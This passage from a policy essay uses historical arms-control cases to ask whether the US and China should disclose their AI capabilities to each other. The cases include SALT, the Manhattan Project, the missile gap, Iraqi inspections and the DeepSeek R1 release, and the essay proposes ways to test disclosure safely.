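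*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends on features such as how many kinds of check a treaty has, how far inspectors can go, and whether a state can refuse them. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF missile treaty 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although biological weapons are extremely dangerous. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored just 14 points more than those on low-risk ones.

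Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them. This is plausible for the Soviet and American treaties, but it is their interpretation of the results, and they did not measure symmetry. It also doesn't fit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which ranked fourth with a score of 49 but required only Iran to open its nuclear sites.

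### Whether disclosure needs parity

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What rivals learned about standing | Balance at the time | Harm to the state that disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval treaties | Little, since everyone could count ships | Unequal, with Japan limited to 60% | None known from the counting |
| British refusal of inspections | Nothing new | Britain weaker than it appeared | Never tested |
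| Test-ban inspections | Nothing, as they never took place | United States far ahead | Never tested |
| SALT I | Little beyond what satellites showed | Roughly equal | None apparent |
| SALT II figures | Official totals and their rate of change | Roughly equal | None apparent |
| START and New START | Warheads per missile, locations and some test results | Roughly equal | A Russian complaint about attacks on its bases |

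Disclosure looks fairly safe in these cases, but governments chose what to disclose. They agreed to limit ships and launchers because rivals could already count them, so the official numbers revealed little. Where disclosure seemed dangerous, as in Britain in 1932 or the Soviet Union in 1963, governments refused, so there is no outcome to study. The record shows that states can judge which disclosures are safe enough to accept, but not that the ones they refused would also have been safe.

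Egel and Vaynman argue that states don't need to be equal to reach an agreement, citing the Iran deal and the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany in 1919. They also note that a leading state may want an agreement to preserve its lead. But in both examples the weaker state did nearly all the disclosing, under pressure or in return for benefits such as sanctions relief. Neither example shows that a leading state would open up to a rival trying to catch up.

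SALT I offered a chance to test this. The United States had tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and the Soviet Union had not. An American interviewed by WGBH said senior Soviet officials had told him their government would have accepted a ban on further tests, even though the ban would have kept it behind. Kissinger thought the Soviet leadership wasn't ready for such a ban, and Washington did not try hard enough to find out. By 1979 the Soviet Union had built its 752 launchers for such missiles.

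An agreement signed when the two sides are nearly equal can also fail if the balance changes. Perkovich argues that if one side gains a disproportionate advantage, the other becomes interested in cheating or leaving.

### From missiles to chips

AI differs from these precedents in the size of the gap and how fast it changes. By the estimates given earlier, the United States' AI chips had about eight times the total computing power of China's at the end of 2025. The totals the superpowers exchanged in SALT II differed by only 10%. The gap in models is smaller, as Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average. If parity makes disclosure acceptable, the two governments might find it easier to exchange test results for released models than chip totals.

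During the SALT I talks, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year to an initial force of about 1,000, so a six-month-old figure was about 10% too low. If a state's stock of chips grew as fast as the world's AI compute, about 3.3 times a year, a six-month-old figure would be 45% too low. To keep the error to 10%, states would have to exchange figures monthly.

Daley raises the more basic objection that the Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A government that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have no such reason for restraint, so the superpowers' calm exchange of missile counts would have little relevance to it.

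The history applies best to national chip totals and worst to training records and unreleased models. Outsiders can already estimate China's chip total to within a factor of about two, so declaring it would resemble the SALT II exchange more than the inspections Britain refused. Outsiders know far less about training records and unreleased models, which resemble telemetry.

Historians could test how much the Cold War exchanges revealed by comparing declassified intelligence estimates with the figures each side declared soon afterwards. They should compare launchers, stored missiles and warheads separately, because satellites could see launchers much better than the other two. If the declarations regularly fell outside the estimates and no harm followed, that would be much better evidence that openness is safe than if they had only confirmed what spies already knew.

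For AI, the two governments could run a similar test before committing to a treaty. Each would give a trusted computer its own chip total and its estimate of the other's, and the computer would report only whether each total fell within the rival's estimate. If so, a full declaration would reveal little. They could also begin by exchanging totals from two years earlier. At the current rate of growth, these would be less than a tenth of what each side had now, and the governments' reactions would indicate whether newer figures were safe to share.

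## What rivals did when they misjudged a gap or learned its size

No government has yet had to react to an exact figure for a rival's AI strength, but we can look at several past rivalries in which one side badly misjudged the other and later learned the truth. Overestimating a rival usually led to more weapons. Learning the truth helped less than advocates of openness might hope, often because governments had already committed themselves.

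### A race against a German bomb

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that nuclear fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was already studying it. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) reports that American scientists came to believe Germany was six months to three years ahead. Their fear was reasonable, because German scientists had discovered fission, and Americans returning from Europe in 1939 reported that many of Germany's best physicists and chemists were working to separate uranium isotopes, which seemed the most direct route to a bomb.

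In June 1942 the Germans decided that separating isotopes was too difficult in wartime, so they gave up on a bomb and turned to reactors for powering ships. Two months later, the US Army set up the Manhattan Project to speed up work on a bomb and catch up with Germany. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, later estimated that Germany had spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research and 200 or 300 million on rockets.

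Secrecy frightened the Americans, but it may also have kept Germany from racing to build a bomb. Hitler knew nothing about the Allied projects and thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war, so he put the money into rockets. If he had known what the Americans were building, he might have ordered a crash programme. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, writes that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep the Germans from finding out about it. But he considers Germany's failure to build a bomb weak evidence that the secrecy worked, because German officials could have heard about the project and either not believed the news or not passed it on.

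### What the Allies did with the good news

British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get an atomic bomb, but American officials were slow to learn this. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) writes that the British scientists seem to have made little effort to alert their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they did hear. In August 1943, an American committee still thought the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" from German atomic bombs.

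In November 1944 an American intelligence unit called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found German physicists' letters and papers. Germany had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Manhattan Project had achieved almost two years earlier. Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's chief scientist, concluded that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

The discovery mattered to military planning at once, according to the memoirs of Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked him whether the army should attack sooner, and accept heavier casualties, to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if necessary, which removed a reason to attack early.

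Some American officials still wanted to be sure. When Heisenberg gave a lecture in Zurich in December, an American agent, Moe Berg, sat in the audience with a pistol and orders to kill him if Berg became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg left without firing. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe in which the risk of preventive war depends more on how soon a rival seems likely to finish a weapon than on whether it is working on one. Berg's orders followed the same logic, so a careless boast could have got Heisenberg killed. If states threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, a laboratory that exaggerated its progress would run a similar risk.

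The news from Strasbourg did not slow work on the American bomb. Goudsmit, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, points out that the first test was still eight months away. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) gives several reasons why work continued. Military planners had been discussing Japanese targets since May 1943, mostly without the scientists' knowledge. The project had also used so much money and material that officials expected Congress to investigate if it produced nothing. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

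Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left in December 1944 because Germany no longer seemed a threat. In his *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that some colleagues stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and others because it might save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He also recalls that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, warns that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual story of a moral stand.

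Rotblat's account became public only in 1985, and his memory of one dinner can't establish why the government built the bomb. But the broader pattern doesn't depend on his account. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the project's aim had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to striking Japan first, so other reasons had replaced the original one by the time it disappeared.

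Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany also partly explains why the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and wanted more time for calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely to happen, but some remained worried until the first test. Fear of Germany may have encouraged haste in the early years, but it can't explain why the test went ahead in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

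Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. His regret suggests that information about a gap can matter far more early than late, because in 1939 there was hardly a project to stop, and the first government grant for atomic research was only $6,000.

American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Officials thought they had plenty of time and let much of their atomic intelligence organisation fall apart after the war. According to Houghton, they expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Five months later President Truman ordered work on a much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Soviet test was a major reason for his decision, so learning that the gap was small sped up the race.

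### Soviet boasts and American missiles

The American missile gap scare of the late 1950s is a better test of whether a weak state should hide its weakness. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Gaither Report, an American government review, warned that by the end of 1959 the Soviet Union could have a "significant" intercontinental missile force, able to destroy American bombers in a surprise attack (RealClearHistory, *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, 2021).

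Bluffing had seemed to work before. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Moscow hinted that it might fire rockets at Britain. In recollections published by the U.S. Department of Defense, an American intelligence analyst repeats a British officer's story that two of the four squadrons on Cyprus and Crete flew home because of the threat. One of the Soviet missiles couldn't reach England, and the Soviets hadn't yet test-fired the one that could. The story is second-hand, but it shows why a weak state might be tempted to exaggerate its strength.

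Declassified American estimates show how far off the guesses about intercontinental missiles were.

| When analysts made the estimate | Date it was for | Soviet missiles or launchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50 to 100, with the Air Force saying at least 120 and the Army and Navy only a few |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

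The Soviet Union had about four long-range missiles in 1961. Weapons and Warfare describes a force that could manage a single launch against four cities: New York, Washington, Chicago and Los Angeles. The 1958 forecast of 500 was more than 100 times too high, mainly because analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, while Khrushchev chose not to build many of the first ones, which were huge and slow to fuel, and waited for better ones.

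American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. From August that year, satellites covered much more of the country. The United States had been ahead in missiles all along. President Kennedy later received estimates that the missile gap was a myth, according to a 50th-anniversary meeting notice in Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, part of a CIA collection on the affair.

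Publicly correcting the mistake was politically awkward. As a candidate, Kennedy had accused the previous administration of letting the country fall behind, though he said disputes over dates and numbers "largely involve difference of degree" (JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*). In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters informally that he had found no missile gap. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalls that opponents called on him and Kennedy to resign, claiming Kennedy had won the election on false premises. McNamara thought the Air Force had misread the evidence in good faith. An AI agreement could face the same problem, because a leader who had warned of a dangerous Chinese lead might not welcome proof that it didn't exist.

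Some officials played down the missile gap without denying it. In talking points from 1961, the government's information chief, Edward R. Murrow, said the gap had limited significance because it concerned only one way of delivering weapons. American bombers were more numerous and could carry larger warheads. In public debate, people had treated a supposed lead in missiles as a lead in military power, much as people today may treat one AI company's best test score as evidence of who is ahead overall.

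### Why better numbers didn't stop the build-up

Kennedy increased spending on long-range missiles in early 1961 and kept the increase when the new estimates arrived. The United States ended up with 1,710 missile launchers on land and in submarines, the total it later declared in SALT II. Fear of a gap was only one cause, since the armed forces wanted the missiles anyway and earlier budgets had paid for many of them.

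McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) is the best evidence that uncertainty affected the size of the US arsenal. He said the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so the United States had to prepare for that possibility. He added that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. McNamara was defending his own decisions, but the admission was awkward for him, which makes it more believable.

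His explanation also shows a limit to openness. By September 1961 satellites had shown that the existing Soviet force was small, but they couldn't show how many missiles Khrushchev would order next. Similarly, a register of AI chips would show rivals how many chips a state has but reveal little about how many it plans to buy. Agreed limits on future purchases would help more.

The episode counts heavily against bluffing. Khrushchev's boasts helped produce an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, ambiguity protects a weak state partly because the stronger state can only decide whether to attack, and can't respond by building more weapons as the United States did.

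There is less evidence that silence does harm than that false claims do. Khrushchev claimed strength he didn't have, whereas China refused for decades to give warhead numbers and mostly avoided such claims. China's silence worried American officials, but it didn't set off a comparable panic in the early decades, when China's arsenal was small. A government that is behind in AI would probably do less harm by keeping quiet than by announcing breakthroughs it hadn't made.

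### Exposing the bluff

On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of business leaders that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. He listed 600 strategic bombers, six missile submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. He said that even after a surprise attack, American forces could still do at least as much damage as the whole Soviet force could threaten. The State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech, according to Time.

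In a 1986 interview with WGBH (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Gilpatric said the speech was aimed at the Soviet Union, which was threatening Western access to Berlin, and at America's NATO allies. He said that after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April, officials wanted Khrushchev to see that they didn't feel weak.

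Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for settling the Berlin crisis four days before the speech, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city the week after it. This timing does not suggest that the speech eased the crisis immediately, though it does not rule out a later calming effect.

More worryingly, exposure may have pushed Khrushchev into a gamble. In May 1962 he decided to send nuclear missiles secretly to Cuba. The Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles that couldn't cross an ocean but could reach much of the United States from Cuba. The plan included 40 launchers, far more than the few intercontinental missiles Khrushchev could rely on in 1961. American spy planes found the sites in October, and the crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

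Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he put missiles in Cuba to protect it from another invasion and to even out the balance of power. Historians disagree about which motive mattered more. The Bay of Pigs had given him a good reason to defend Cuba whatever Gilpatric said, and he may have got the idea from the American missiles in Turkey. But the second motive fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a hostile state will take its greatest risks when it is somewhat behind and can still hope to catch up.

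Khrushchev already knew how far behind he was when Gilpatric gave his speech. He learned from it that the Americans knew too and that bluffing would no longer work. If the speech contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba, it did so by ending his bluff. A state that is behind in AI and has exaggerated its strength could react in the same way to an inspection, even if it learned nothing new about the gap.

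A state that is ahead may also be tempted to attack. At a National Security Council meeting in July 1961, military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise nuclear attack. The American Prospect (1994), which published a record of the meeting, writes that some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently expected the United States to have enough missiles for a successful first strike in late 1963. Kennedy asked about timing and effects, but the record doesn't show that he seriously considered attacking. Even so, the meeting shows that Soviet leaders had reason to want to hide their weakness.

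### Iraq's refusals

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to let inspectors check. Iraq destroyed most of the weapons but obstructed the inspectors for years. In 2003 the United States led an invasion, claiming that Iraq still had such weapons, but found no stockpiles.

Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, may have wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. The two countries had fought a long war in the 1980s, and Iraq's army was much weaker after 1991. Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit UN weapons inspectors. If so, his deliberate ambiguity may have deterred Iran but provoked the United States, a stronger enemy.

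Coe and Vaynman argue instead that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz also concludes that Saddam was mainly protecting his own security. On this view, doubts about Iraq's weapons were a side effect of hiding the people and places that kept him in power.

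Saddam's statement is compatible with both explanations. He also told the FBI that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage, which describes a fear of revealing targets rather than a plan to fake an arsenal. Iraq also repeatedly said it had no banned weapons. A government that wanted to keep Iran guessing might still say this in public, but Iraq was hardly trying to look armed as Khrushchev had. The security explanation therefore seems to account better for how Iraq handled inspections, although fear of Iran probably made openness less attractive.

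American officials misread the refusals because they expected an innocent state to cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has banned weapons, and that an armed state would always obstruct inspectors. If an unarmed state would do so only 10% of the time, obstruction raises the chance that the state is armed to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

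If an unarmed state would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time to protect other secrets, obstruction raises the chance that a state is armed only to about 53%. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on what it thinks an honest state has to hide.

If Saddam was trying to deter Iran, the lesson for AI is that a government should worry about which rivals will hear its hints of strength. If he was protecting himself, the lesson is that a government could reduce suspicion by keeping inspections separate from its other secrets. China, for example, might refuse to admit inspectors to a data centre because its security services also use the site, and American officials could wrongly conclude that it was hiding a training run. Agreeing beforehand on managed access, as states did for chemical plants, would make a refusal less alarming.

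### Washington's reaction to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Many Americans had thought China was further behind. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Many people took a widely quoted figure of less than $6 million as the full cost of matching an American laboratory, which made the surprise larger than it should have been. DeepSeek had given that figure for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. An accurate number can mislead a rival about the gap if it covers only part of the work, which is a good reason for a treaty to define exactly what states must declare.

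The policy effects are harder to establish. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day R1 came out, but he had promised to do so during the campaign. The next day, before the market had reacted, he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Neither decision was a response to R1. But within weeks, members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices, and some cited it when they called for tighter chip controls.

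In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to meet earlier export rules, and a few months later it began to allow them again. DeepSeek probably strengthened the case for the restriction, though officials had already been considering one. The episode shows that evidence of a smaller gap can cause alarm and hostile proposals. It is weak evidence that the news about DeepSeek made American developers less careful, because nobody measured how much safety work they did before and after it.

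### Trump's case for keeping the lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Asked about this the next day, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He didn't reject all rules, but he didn't name any he wanted.

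On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi, standing beside Trump hours later, said AI should always remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted Xi's words as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. If that reading is right, Trump had misdescribed China's position, and he could not have learned this from counting China's chips.

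Trump cited the American lead as a reason to keep going, which counts against the view that a known lead makes the leader more careful. In the race models, a leader with a wide margin has room to slow down. Trump may think the margin is too small to give up any of it, or that winning matters so much that no margin is large enough. Precise evidence of a wide lead might reassure him in the first case but would make little difference in the second.

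But public statements are a poor guide to what a government will do. Two days before that post, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That same week, Bessent offered China the incident alert system. Although Trump wanted to stay ahead, he was evidently open to some cooperation.

There is also some evidence that a company can slow down without being sure of its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that nobody can leave the race. Altman did not say how far ahead OpenAI thought it was at the time, so this doesn't show whether knowing the size of the gap helped.

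### How to get better evidence

These cases are a biased sample. Historians know about the missile gap because American satellites exposed it and officials later opened the archives. If secrecy keeps a rival from racing, as it may have done with Germany in 1942, there is no crisis to study. The United States also did the misjudging in nearly all of these cases, and its open politics may have made its scares more public than most.

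Another problem is that hostility makes governments both more secretive and quicker to arm, so comparing secretive rivals with open ones would exaggerate the harm secrecy does. Historians would learn more from moments when a new source of information suddenly corrected an estimate for reasons unrelated to politics, as satellite pictures did in 1961. They could compare the number of missiles the Pentagon planned to buy just before and just after that September's estimate, and do the same for other countries and weapons.

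Soviet records from the spring of 1962 could help show whether the exposure of Khrushchev's bluff led him to gamble on putting missiles in Cuba. The case that it did would be much stronger if notes showed him and his colleagues discussing Gilpatric's speech. If they talked almost entirely about defending Cuba, governments would have less reason to fear that a rival will gamble when its bluff is exposed.

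War games could directly test how the size of a gap, and knowledge of it, affect AI rivals. Organisers would set the gap between teams at random, then randomly choose which teams to tell exactly how far ahead or behind they were and which to give only a rough range. They would measure how much each team spent on safety, whether it sabotaged its rival, and whether it accepted inspections. The results would show whether real players respond to wide and narrow gaps as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts.

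Such a study would have to be large. Suppose half the teams cut safety when they know only a rough range for the gap, and 30% do when they know its size. Researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing level, close and wide races separately would take about 540 games. AI war games with officials usually run only a handful of times, so most of the players would have to be students or AI systems. Researchers could run a smaller set with officials to see whether officials behave the same way.
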